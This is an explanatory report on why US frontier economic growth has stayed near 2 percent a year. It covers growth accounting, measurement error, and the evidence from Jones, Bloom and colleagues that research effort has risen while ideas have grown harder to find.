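# Why frontier economic growth stayed near two percent despite repeated general-purpose technologies

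## The two percent record and how growth is measured

Economic growth is the increase over time in the goods and services an economy produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. They adjust GDP for inflation to get "real" GDP, which can be compared across years, and divide it by population to get a rough measure of living standards. Frontier growth is the growth of real GDP per person in the economy with the most advanced technology, which has been the United States since about 1870.

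US GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to above $50,000 in 2014, measured in 2009 dollars, according to Charles Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2016). That is a nearly seventeenfold increase, or about 2 percent a year. Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years, so at 2 percent income doubles about every 35 years. Over those 144 years, income doubled slightly more than four times.

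US economic growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, a figure Jones gives in both *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023) and *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Over the same period, American industry adopted steam, then electricity, then the computer. Economists call these general-purpose technologies because many industries use them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. The steady growth is puzzling because at least one of them might have been expected to raise the growth rate and keep it up. Jones (2023) examines the steam engine, electricity, the internal combustion engine, tractors and semiconductors, and concludes that none of them accelerated growth.

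### Why the United States stands for the frontier

An economy behind the frontier can grow by adopting machines and methods that others have already worked out, which the leader cannot do. It also tends to have little capital per worker, so each extra machine adds more to output. Suppose a country starts with a quarter of American income and draws level over fifty years, while the United States keeps growing at 2 percent a year. The follower has to average about 4.8 percent a year, and it can do so without inventing anything. This source of growth runs out near the frontier. Fernald and Jones (2014) point out in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* that Japanese GDP per person peaked at 86 percent of the American level in 1995 and then fell to 75 percent, though they admit that standard theory does not easily explain the fall. Rapid growth in a country that is catching up is therefore poor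 evidence of how fast new technology can raise income, and the leader's growth rate is much better evidence.

Britain was the leader before the United States, and it grew more slowly. Historians disagree about when the United States overtook it. Angus Maddison's original estimates, published in 1990, put the change in the early twentieth century. Ward and Devereux argued in 2003 that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s, and Broadberry disputed this, according to Our World in Data's *GDP per capita Maddison Project Database* (2025). The Maddison Project, which now maintains the series, has since adjusted both countries' figures. The adjusted figures are level until about 1870, after which the United States pulls ahead, according to Capital as Power's *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*.

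On either chronology, Britain lost ground to the United States, where income per person grew by 1.76 percent a year before 1929, so British growth over those decades must have been lower. American growth was also slower before 1870. The blog Nintil calculates from Maddison's data that US GDP per person has grown by 1.76 percent a year since 1800 and by 1.95 percent since 1870, which implies about 1.4 percent a year from 1800 to 1870. The two percent rate therefore describes the period since 1870 and is not a constant of industrial economies.

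### How steady the rate has been

The logarithm of US GDP per person closely follows a straight line with a slope of just under 2 percent a year, and Fernald and Jones put average growth for 1870 to 2007 at 2.03 percent. Growth over shorter periods varies around that figure. Gavin Wright's *Science, Technology, and Productivity* (2006) reproduces Maddison's estimates of output per hour of work. Robert Gordon's *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) extends the data on both GDP per person and output per hour to 2013.

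| Period | GDP per person, % a year | Output per hour, % a year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to the Depression | 1.76 (1870–1929) | 1.92 (1870–1913) | Fernald and Jones; Wright |
| Two wars and the Depression | 1.61 (1913–50) | 2.48 (1913–50) | Wright |
| Mid-century | 2.50 (1950–73) | 2.77 (1950–73) | Fernald and Jones; Wright |
| Slowdown | 1.82 (1973–95) | 1.38 (1972–96) | Fernald and Jones; Gordon |
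| Revival | 2.18 (1996–2004) | 2.54 (1996–2004) | Gordon |
| Weak years | 0.76 (2004–13) | 1.33 (2004–13) | Gordon |

The Great Depression is the largest break in the series, but income per person returned to trend after falling far below it in the 1930s. Growth theory predicts this recovery, since a financial crisis does not destroy knowledge. The fast growth after 1950 and the slowdown after 1973 lasted too long to be attributed to the business cycle. Gordon's explanation of the mid-century peak comes later in this report. Growth revived in the late 1990s as the internet spread, and the revival lasted about eight years. According to Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, its end was unrelated to the financial crisis of 2008, because the slowdown began before the crisis and occurred in industries that produce information technology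 or use a lot of it.

Output per hour has grown much less steadily than output per person. Gordon starts from the identity that output per person equals output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person. Growth of output per hour fell from 2.36 percent a year in 1891–1972 to 1.38 percent in 1972–96, but growth of output per person barely changed, because women were entering paid work and hours per person rose by 0.57 percent a year. Between 1913 and 1950, by contrast, the working week shrank, so output per hour grew much faster than output per person. Part of the steadiness of growth in output per person is therefore luck in the timing of changes in working hours. A theory about technology has to explain growth in output per hour, which has ranged from about 1.3 to 2.8 percent a year over spans of a decade or more.

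Wright warns that growth rates for sub-periods depend heavily on the end dates. Dating the slowdown from 1978 to 1995 instead of 1973 to 1998 lowers growth in output per hour from 1.74 percent to under 1.50. A logarithmic chart also makes any series that rises a long way look steadier than it is. Nintil demonstrates this by taking an exponential curve, adding noise and several bumps, and raising its growth rate by a tenth partway through; a plain exponential still fits the result. The same problem affects the real series, where half a percentage point of extra growth for fifty years would make people 28 percent richer but take up less than a tenth of the height of a chart showing a seventeenfold rise.

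Decade averages show more of the movement. *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025) includes a table, compiled from official data, in which GDP per person grew by 2.96 percent a year in 1961–70 and by 0.82 percent in 2001–10. From 2007 to 2025 the average was 1.21 percent. Eighteen years at that rate leave income about 13 percent below where 2 percent growth would have put it. Eighteen years of data are not enough to tell whether long-run growth has slowed or the economy is in a long dip like the one it recovered from after the 1930s. The record does rule out a lasting rise in the growth rate, since no rate well above 2 percent has held for more than about a generation in a century and a half of new technologies.

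The latest US productivity figures are close to the long-run average. In November 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave a first estimate of 2.1 percent growth for the year to the third quarter. The Bureau raised that to 2.4 percent on 8 December, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Growth in the third quarter alone was 4.9 percent at an annual rate, but single quarters vary widely. The rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then 1.6 and 0.8 percent in the next two quarters.

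Averages over several years are more useful. From late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year, on the November data in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The weak years seem to be over, then, and growth has gone back to normal. (These figures cover nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP in 2025, so they do not line up exactly with Gordon's, which cover the whole economy.)

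### Total factor productivity and growth accounting

Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, because they are better trained, or because the same people and equipment produce more than they used to. Growth accounting is the method for separating these. Robert Solow set it out in 1957, and the core of it is one subtraction:

growth of TFP = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labour's share × growth of labour)

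Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The capital and labour shares are the fractions of national income that go to owners of capital and to workers. Each share is an estimate of how much output would rise if that input alone grew by 1 percent.

In 2025, for example, output in American private nonfarm business grew by 2.6 percent, capital by 2.7 percent and labour by 1.1 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Labour here means hours worked, adjusted for the skills of the workforce. Weighting capital by roughly three-eighths and labour by roughly five-eighths gives growth of 1.7 percent in combined inputs. That leaves 0.9 percentage points of output growth unexplained, which the Bureau, using unrounded data, publishes as TFP growth of 0.8 percent. The same method attributes the year's 2.2 percent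 growth in output per hour to more capital per hour (0.9 points), a more skilled workforce (0.4) and TFP (0.8), with a small difference due to rounding.

Growth in TFP, the measure closest to technology, has been very uneven. The Bureau estimates that TFP grew by 0.9 percent a year in the 1990s, 1.3 percent in 2000–07, 0.6 percent in 2007–19 and 1.0 percent in 2019–25. Wright describes TFP growth accelerating after the First World War, then almost disappearing after the early 1970s.

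Wright objects to treating TFP as a synonym for technology, as economists often do. TFP is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it contains every error in the other terms. Moses Abramovitz called it a "measure of our ignorance". It also includes gains from better management and from workers moving from inefficient firms to efficient ones. TFP also misses some technical progress. If a company pays for research and statisticians count that spending as investment, part of the result appears as capital growth.

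Comparisons between sources can also mislead because sources divide the credit for growth between technology and capital differently. When technology improves, new equipment becomes worth buying, and companies buy it. The Bureau credits the resulting growth to capital. Many growth theorists credit it to the technology, and count capital as a separate cause only if it grows faster than output, which it has not done by much over the long run. A stable ratio of capital to output was one of the regularities that Nicholas Kaldor listed in 1961, and Jones and Romer (2010) started from that list. With capital's share at three-eighths, one point of TFP growth in the Bureau's sense supports about 1.6 points of growth in output per hour once investment has caught up. TFP growth of around 1 percent can therefore underlie income growth of 2 percent.

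Jones's 2023 paper uses the theorists' convention for the period since the 1950s. Jones attributes 1.3 points of the 2 percent annual growth in GDP per person to TFP, 0.5 to education and skill, 0.2 to a rising share of people in work, and none to capital. The contribution from education cannot continue indefinitely. Americans added nearly a year of schooling per decade for most of the twentieth century, but recent generations have added very little.

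### Industry shares and the elasticity of substitution

National growth is the average of industry growth rates, weighted by each industry's share of total output at current prices. In an invented economy with three industries, computing is 5 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year, other goods are 25 percent and grow by 3 percent, and services are 70 percent and grow by 0.5 percent. These industries contribute 1.0, 0.75 and 0.35 percentage points, so the economy grows by only 2.1 percent, even though computing grows forty times as fast as services.

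If computers then become so cheap that the industry's share of spending halves to 2.5 percent, and services take up the difference, national growth falls to 1.6 percent even though no industry has slowed down. It falls because computers have less weight in the average. Statistical agencies now update these weights every year. Older series fixed them in a base year, and Wright shows that estimates with different base years diverge more the further they get from those years.

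An industry's share can shrink or grow as its product gets cheaper, depending on the elasticity of substitution (σ). This measures how readily buyers replace one good with another. If the price of one good falls by 1 percent relative to another, buyers raise the quantity of the first relative to the second by σ percent.

Suppose a firm divides its budget equally between machine work and human work, and the relative price of machine work halves. With σ at 0.5, the firm uses about 1.4 times as much machine work per hour of human work. Each unit costs half as much relative to human work, so the machines' share of the budget falls from 50 to 41 percent. With σ at 2, the firm uses four times as much and the share rises to 67 percent. With σ at 1, the increase in use offsets the lower price and the share stays at 50 percent.

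When σ is below one, progress in one part of the economy shrinks that part's share, and growth depends increasingly on the parts that improve slowly. When σ is above one, the fast-improving part comes to dominate the economy. Several explanations for steady growth depend on whether σ is above or below one, as does most of the disagreement about what automation will do.

### Whether mismeasurement could account for the steadiness

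Real GDP is spending divided by a price index, so any error in the index becomes an error in growth. The usual suspicion is that statisticians miss improvements in quality. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, its true price has halved, and an index that records no change misses the gain. New goods are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price.

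William Nordhaus's history of lighting, from the 1990s, is the classic case of price mismeasurement. Nordhaus measured the cost of light itself rather than the cost of candles, lamps or bulbs, and found that conventional methods had overstated the rise in its price since 1800 by a factor of roughly a thousand. That is an error of three to four percentage points a year for almost two centuries. If price measures across the whole economy had errors like this, the growth statistics would be nearly worthless.

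Measurement errors like the one for light probably do not hide much faster growth across the economy. Correcting an error of 3.6 points in a good that takes 1 percent of spending would add less than 0.04 points to national growth. To hide 2 points of growth a year, goods as badly measured as light would have to make up more than half of all spending. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019), by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, is the best-known attempt at an economy-wide estimate. It covers only the growth missed when a new product drives out an old one, because agencies often assume that the old product's quality-adjusted price moved in line with the prices of products that survived. The paper puts this missed growth at about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013.

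Half a point of growth is a lot of money, but if the statistics missed that much every year, true growth would have been 2.5 percent instead of 2, and just as steady. Mismeasurement can explain the puzzle only if the understatement grew when new technologies raised growth. Suppose computers raised growth to 4 percent from 1990 on while the statistics continued to show 2. By 2020 true income would have been about 80 percent above the recorded figure. More modest claims still require large errors. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1996–2004 pace after 2004 and the statistics missed it, they would have been missing about 11 percent of output by 2013.

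There is little evidence that measurement error has grown like this. Aghion and colleagues found that missing growth did not increase much after 2005. Wright makes the same point about the slowdown of the 1970s, arguing that the biases had always existed and nobody has shown that they got worse. Free online services are often proposed as the missing output, and Jones responds by looking at manufacturing, which statisticians measure best. If the slowdown were an illusion created by hard-to-measure services, manufacturing should have escaped it. Instead, TFP growth in manufacturing fell from 1.6 percent a year before 2003 to 0.4 percent afterwards, a sharper fall than in private business as a whole, where it went from 1.1 to 0.6 percent.

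The strongest version of the argument is that the economy has been moving toward services, where output is hard to define. Some studies find zero or negative productivity growth in construction, insurance, banking and health. The total error could therefore have grown even though the measurement of each industry got no worse. But the effect is modest. If statisticians understate growth in such industries by one percentage point a year, and the industries' share of the economy rises from 40 to 70 percent, the national error grows by 0.3 points. Correcting for that would make the recent slowdown milder but would not turn it into a boom.

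The early figures are at least as questionable as the recent ones. Fernald and Jones attribute part of the faster growth after 1929 to better price indexes and to the decision to count some intellectual investment as output. Correcting the earlier figures in the same way would raise the growth rate before 1929 and bring it closer to the later rate. A larger correction would push it above the later rate, so that growth would appear to have slowed. Gordon notes that GDP has always left out large benefits to consumers, such as the removal of horses and their manure from city streets as motor vehicles replaced them between 1900 and 1930. If the statistics missed more of the benefits of electricity and cars than they miss of the benefits of smartphones, the true growth rate has been falling for a long time, even though the measured rate looks steady.

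Errors in the estimated level of income have little effect on average growth over such a long span. If true income in 1870 were 10 percent higher than the accepted figure, average growth from then to 2007 would be only 0.07 percentage points a year lower. Nintil adds that GDP series from several organisations broadly agree. This is reasonable evidence against arithmetic mistakes, but weaker evidence that the series measure quality change correctly, because the organisations rely on much the same national price indexes. Errors of around half a point a year are likely, so growth could have been either flat or gently falling. To hide a real acceleration, an error would have to be several times larger and start at about the time the new technology arrived.

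If growth really has been steady, something has been offsetting the new technologies. New ideas may have become harder to find, so that it took more and more research effort to sustain the same growth. Each general-purpose technology may also have spread so slowly that it replaced the last one as a source of growth instead of adding to it. Or the technologies may have transformed the industries they reached, while spending and work moved to industries and tasks that improve slowly, and demand for the newly cheap goods levelled off.

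## Rising research effort against rising idea costs

If ideas became harder to find, growth could stay level only because the number of researchers rose fast enough to compensate. Charles Jones has argued for this view since the 1990s. Most of the evidence concerns how many people do research and how much progress they make for their effort.

### Romer's model and Jones's objection

Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) starts from a difference between ideas and objects. Equipping a million workers with computers takes a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which somebody has to write only once. Economists call ideas nonrival because many people can use the same idea at once. A company that wants to double its output can build a second factory with the same machines and number of workers, without inventing the product again. Income per person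 therefore depends on the number of machines per worker and the total stock of ideas.

Romer also needed an equation for where ideas come from, which economists call an idea production function. Its simplest form is:

growth rate of A = α × R

Here A is technology, or the stock of ideas, measured so that a 1 percent rise in A raises income per person by 1 percent. R is the number of researchers and α is a constant. If a million researchers produce growth of 2 percent a year, a million will always produce 2 percent, and two million will produce 4 percent. A permanent subsidy to research would permanently raise the growth rate.

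Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that the number of researchers had multiplied but growth had not risen. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the best-known later test, finds that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s. In Romer's equation, growth is proportional to research effort, R, so an economy growing at 2 percent in the 1930s would have been growing at 46 percent by the 2000s.

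### The growth formula

Jones kept the nonrivalry and changed the idea production function so that ideas get dearer as they accumulate. The version in Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, is:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

If the exponent λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers at a given moment less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When it is above zero, the same research team produces smaller percentage gains as technology advances. Setting λ to one and β to zero gives Romer's equation.

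The formula for long-run growth follows in a few steps. Suppose technology grows at a constant rate. The left side of the equation is then not changing, so the right side cannot be changing either. R^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of R, and A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The product stays constant only if these cancel:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A

Dividing both sides by β gives:

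growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research (r), is the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort rises permanently by 1 percent. Growth now depends on how fast the number of researchers is rising, rather than on how many there are, as in Romer's model. A subsidy that doubles research raises growth for some years and leaves income permanently higher, but the growth rate gradually returns to its original level.

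The number of researchers, R, can grow faster than the population for a long time if a rising share of people go into research, but that share cannot exceed one. In the long run, R can grow only as fast as the population, so income per person grows at r times the rate of population growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because researchers produce the growth but population growth sets its long-run rate.

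Fernald and Jones report that between 1950 and 2007 technology, measured in the theory's units, grew by 1.61 percent a year, while the number of researchers in the advanced economies grew by 4.2 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 0.38 for the formula. At that value, permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually raises technology by about 30 percent, and doubling technology takes about six times as many researchers.

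With no duplication (λ = 1), an r of 0.38 puts β at about 2.6. Any β above one means that a fixed team's progress shrinks over time in absolute terms as well as in percentage terms. The calculation assumes that growth was constant over the period. This is roughly true, but, as Fernald and Jones point out, it does not show that the economy was on a path it could sustain indefinitely.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

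Research productivity is the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. In Romer's equation it is the constant α, so a direct test of the equation is whether research productivity has stayed constant.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured the output of research by TFP growth in each decade. They measured the input by American investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. They divided this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to convert it into a number of researchers. If researchers' pay doubles, a laboratory needs twice the budget to keep the same staff, so counting dollars would make research seem less productive even if nothing about it had changed. Dividing by average earnings also counts someone who earns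 twice the average as two people, which is a crude allowance for talent.

Research productivity, measured as TFP growth divided by research effort, fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, or 5.1 percent a year. Research effort rose by a factor of 23, while TFP growth fell by a factor of 1.8. The decline therefore mostly restates Jones's 1995 observation, since any measure of growth per researcher has to fall when the number of researchers rises and growth does not.

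The aggregate figure can mislead because the number of products may grow along with the number of researchers, a weakness that Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto, Alwyn Young and other economists identified in the late 1990s. If there are 23 times as many researchers and 23 times as many kinds of product, each product still has the same number of researchers, and research productivity per product could be constant. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied particular products, for which they could count the research aimed at one goal. Where the table gives a range, they used more than one measure of research effort.

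| Case | Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity, % a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | TFP | 1930–2015 | −5.1 |
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8 |
| US agriculture | TFP | 1970–2007 | −3.7 |
| Corn | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −9.9 to −6.2 |
| Soybeans | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −7.3 to −4.4 |
| Wheat | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.1 to −3.3 |
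| Cotton | Yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.4 to +1.3 |
| New drugs | Number approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5 |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −7.2 to −3.7 |
| All cancers | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −5.7 to −0.6 |
| Listed companies | Sales growth | Three decades | −11.1 |

The 2017 draft of Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* has nearly the same numbers as the published article. Its summary table puts the decline for the whole economy at 5.3 percent a year and β at 3.4, compared with 5.1 percent and about 3.1 in the published article, which added agriculture as a whole, the TFP of the chip industry, and Census data on firms.

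Computer chips are the most famous case. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or 35 percent growth a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace for over four decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Estimates of the fall in research productivity depend on whose research is counted. Bloom and colleagues' 2018 slides put it at eightfold on a narrow definition, 26-fold on a broad one and 347-fold for Intel alone.

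Because Intel dominated the spending, Nintil suspected that one company had become bad at research while ideas were no scarcer. Nintil recalculated the figures from 1995 to 2015 using only the chip manufacturer TSMC and suppliers of chipmaking equipment. The result held, since effective research still rose about eightfold while transistor counts grew at a steady rate.

Research productivity fell quickly in chipmaking, the industry that improved the most, because chipmakers expanded research, and so used up the easier improvements, faster than any other industry. But β measures how much harder ideas become to find per unit of progress, rather than per year. Dividing the 7 percent annual fall in research productivity by the 35 percent annual growth in transistors gives a β of only 0.2, the lowest in the study. The β for the whole economy is about 3.

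Crops have the opposite pattern, with modest progress and severe diminishing returns. American yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on improving corn seed rose 23-fold from 1969. Research effort still rose more than fivefold when pesticides and other crop protection are included, although spending on these grew more slowly. Cotton is the exception, because effort on this broader measure rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity improved slightly.

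In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year had little trend, while research spending adjusted for pay grew by 6 percent a year. Counting drugs gives minor and major ones equal weight, so Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided them by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on the disease. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. Counting publications instead of trials nearly eliminates the overall decline for cancer, which makes this the least secure part of the evidence. Publications are also a poor measure of research effort, and death rates depend on other factors, such as smoking.

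For listed companies, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment and sales per worker. Research productivity fell by an average of about 9 percent a year across all the samples. It fell in more than 85 percent of firms with at least three decades of data, but rose in 22 percent of the 1,712 firms with two decades. Sales growth is a loose measure of ideas, since a company can gain customers through advertising or lose them to imports. Bloom and colleagues also left out any decade in which a firm shrank, though including those decades with growth set at 1 percent hardly changes the result.

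The aggregate finding survives other reasonable ways of counting. Perhaps college graduates became less exceptional as more people went to college, so that their average pay understates the rise in pay for a researcher of given ability. Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019) allows for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to pay growth, which reduces the annual decline in research productivity to 4.1 percent and β to 2.5. A simple headcount of American researchers rises at much the same pace as the spending measure. Nearly all of these estimates have the same sign, but the true β for the economy could easily be 2 or 4. (Later work with patents and firm records disputes whether falling research productivity means that ideas themselves are scarcer, which is the subject of the next section.)

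### What the two percent consisted of

If growth depends on rising research effort, we also need to know why that effort rose. Ordinary growth accounting does not break down TFP growth, but Jones's version divides it between a rise in the share of people doing research, which economists call research intensity, and a larger population, which supplies more researchers at any given share.

| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | Fernald and Jones: output per hour, 1950–2007 | Jones: GDP per person, since the 1950s |
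| --- | --- | --- |
| Education and skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | not included | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | not separated | 0.3 |
| Rising research intensity | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Education contributed about half a percent a year to growth, since each additional year of schooling raises productivity by 5 to 7 percent and took a decade to add. Employment also contributed, as the share of the population in work rose from about 55 to 62 percent.

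"Better allocation of talent" refers to the decline of discrimination. White men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010, according to Hsieh, Hurst, Jones and Klenow (2019). Many talented women and Black Americans had been doing jobs that made little use of their abilities, and moving them into better ones raised output without any new technology. Jones (2023) takes the 0.3-point figure from the same study but treats it as a rough guess, since other research suggests that capital and labour in American manufacturing became less well allocated over time.

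That leaves 1.0 point for ideas. To divide it, Jones assumes that r is one-third and that the labour force grows by 1 percent a year. Population growth then contributes a third of a point and rising research intensity contributes the rest, which implies that intensity rose by 2 percent a year. The contribution of research intensity is therefore a remainder that depends on the assumed r. Jones acknowledges that the growth of ideas alone cannot determine both r and the growth of research.

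Investment in intellectual property provides a separate check on Jones's remainder of 2 percent. Jones's 2023 paper shows that this investment rose from about 1 percent of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years. Its share of GDP therefore grew about 2.1 percent a year over some 85 years, so the remainder is about the right size for the United States. Fernald and Jones get a larger contribution from research intensity mainly because they count researchers across the advanced economies, whose numbers grew faster than Jones's figures imply. The wider count is better in principle because American companies also use ideas from countries such as Germany and Japan, but nobody knows how much weight to give a foreign researcher.

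On either version, about four-fifths of growth since 1950 came from sources that cannot continue forever. People cannot spend their whole lives in school, the share of people in work cannot exceed 100 percent, the gains from removing discrimination end once it is gone, and research intensity has a ceiling too. Only the part due to population growth, 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points, could continue indefinitely, and only if the population keeps growing.

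So the 2 percent rate was steady partly by coincidence. The theory doesn't require the temporary sources of growth to add up to the same total in every half-century. If the education boom had come earlier, or women had entered the professions later, the growth rate would have varied more.

### How soon growth should slow

Research intensity may still be far from its ceiling. If the share of GDP going to intellectual property continues to double every 35 years, it will reach 24 percent in about seventy years, which would be strange but not impossible. Education is closer to its limit, and much of the half percentage point it adds to annual growth may already be disappearing.

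If the growth of research effort dropped suddenly, technology growth would slow only gradually. In Fernald and Jones's figures, the number of researchers grew by 4.2 percent a year. If that rate fell to 1 percent, in line with past labour force growth, the formula puts eventual technology growth at 0.38 percent. But because today's large research workforce would remain, the idea production function implies growth of about 1.2 percent after ten years and 1.0 percent after twenty. The slowdown takes longer when β is lower. Jones calculates that an economy slowing from 2 percent toward 1 percent completes half the slowdown in 14 years if β is 3, and in 203 years if β is 0.2.

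Growth in research effort has slowed. American research employment grew by 3.2 percent a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1 percent from 2002 to 2014. In Japan, growth fell from 3.3 to 0.5 percent a year, and in fifteen European Union countries it fell from 3.7 to 3.1 percent. Jones suggests this slowdown as a possible reason for the weak productivity growth that began around the same time.

Slower hiring of researchers fits the timing of the productivity slowdown, but its effect looks too small. With r at 0.38 and growth initially at its long-run rate, a drop in research growth from 3.2 to 2.1 percent would lower technology growth by about 0.1 percentage points over the first ten years, while TFP growth in American private business fell by half a point. Slower hiring can explain only a small part of such a large and sudden fall. It would also imply a further slow decline, so the partial recovery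 of productivity since 2019 must have another cause.

Population is the larger long-run worry. Women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, and a population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. Growth in the model eventually stops if the number of researchers falls. If research effort shrank by 1 percent a year from now on, all future research would add up to only a hundred years of work at today's level. With Fernald and Jones's numbers, that would raise technology to at most about 1.9 times its present level. Continued growth at 1.61 percent would reach that level in about forty years.

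Better education is unlikely to make up for having fewer researchers. Twenty years of schooling makes a researcher more productive than someone with none, but this gain happens only once, because the next generation with the same schooling is no more productive. Education could make up the difference only if each generation learned proportionally more per hour of study than the last, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of this.

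The supply of researchers can still rise for decades without population growth. China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan together, and in 1970 hardly any of their people worked at the technological frontier. China awarded almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it awarded 25 percent more than the United States. Women were 4 percent of American inventors in 1976 and 12 percent in 2020. In the rich countries plus China and Russia, the number of researchers rose 1.9-fold between 1994 and 2015, or about 3 percent a year, so research effort worldwide was still growing much faster than population. Machines that do research would also add to the supply.

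### Why the two trends nearly cancelled out

Rising research effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas have nearly offset each other for most of a century, which would be a suspicious coincidence if the two trends had separate causes. Semi-endogenous growth theory partly explains this by linking them, since each discovery makes further ideas harder to find. If the number of researchers starts rising faster, technology advances faster, but this uses up the easier improvements sooner and pulls growth back down. If research slows, the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly. Growth therefore moves toward r times the growth rate of research effort, whether it starts above or below that value.

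Growth also responds slowly to changes in research effort. In the economy Fernald and Jones describe, technology grows at 1.61 percent a year. If the number of researchers grows by 6.2 percent a year for a decade instead of 4.2, technology growth reaches only about 1.9 percent by the end of the decade. Fairly large swings in research hiring would therefore hardly show on a chart covering 150 years.

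The offset was also less exact than the chart of GDP per person suggests. In Bloom and colleagues' data, TFP growth was lower by a factor of 1.8 in the 2000s than in the 1930s, which means research effort did not keep up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Income per person stayed closer to its trend partly because education and women's employment were also rising.

But there is still no explanation of why research effort has grown by around 4 percent a year for so long. Nintil, following the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that this needs no special explanation, because GDP grows exponentially, so research budgets do too, and exponentially growing inputs should be expected to produce steady progress.

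GDP growth explains less of the rise in research effort than it seems to, because pay also grows with GDP. A research budget that is a constant share of GDP can pay for more researchers only as fast as the workforce grows, about 1 percent a year. Most of the other 3 percentage points of annual growth in research effort had to come from a rising share of GDP going to research, and the theory does not explain why that share should rise smoothly, or at all. Jones's simplest model treats the share as a constant that the economist chooses.

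The evidence is also incomplete. Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide series begins in the 1930s and Fernald and Jones's accounting in 1950, but American income had been growing at 1.76 percent a year since 1870. Even now, research budgets rarely include work by tinkerers, engineers and founders of new companies. If such work was common in 1900, total research effort has grown more slowly than measured effort, and r is higher than 0.38.

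Another assumption is that a single β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find at all levels of technology. Fernald and Jones adopt it because balanced growth requires it, but they warn that the real relationship could have any shape. Ideas might become easier to find for a while after a breakthrough, as they did in cancer research before the mid-1980s, or they might run out.

Nintil asks why new ideas should take more research effort to find. A particle accelerator is much harder to build than Marie Curie's laboratory was, but today's physicists also have computers and better materials. Research productivity falls only if problems get harder faster than tools improve, and Nintil admits it has no good explanation for why they would. Bloom and colleagues' data show that productivity fell in most of the areas they examined, but they don't explain the decline.

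## Whether ideas really are getting harder to find

Scarcer ideas would explain the fall in research productivity, but so would other changes. Research might have spread over more products, companies might have become worse at turning inventions into output, or the researchers they added might have been less able than the ones they already had. Technology also may not naturally improve by a constant percentage each year, in which case a falling growth rate per researcher is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

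### Research spread over more products

Young, Peretto and Howitt, and also Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, built the growing number of products into models that keep Romer's constant research productivity but don't predict that growth speeds up as the population grows. They assume that research improves one product line at a time, so a better engine does nothing for shampoo. With N product lines, Romer's equation becomes:

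growth rate of A = α × R / N

A larger population supplies more researchers, R, but also more customers, which makes it profitable to launch a larger number of products, N. If R and N both double, each product has as many researchers as before and growth does not change. Growth depends on the share of people who do research, so a permanent research subsidy raises growth permanently, as in Romer's model.

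But the share of people doing research has risen as well. Between the 1930s and the 2000s the American population grew about 2.3-fold and research effort grew 23-fold. If product lines kept pace with population, research per line rose about tenfold, and growth should have risen tenfold too. The models fit the record only if the number of lines also rose about 23-fold. Jones raised another objection in 1999, that growth stays constant in these models only if the number of lines grows exactly in proportion to population. Growth accelerates if lines multiply a little more slowly, because researchers accumulate on each one, while if lines multiply a little faster, research on each thins out and its improvement slows towards nothing.

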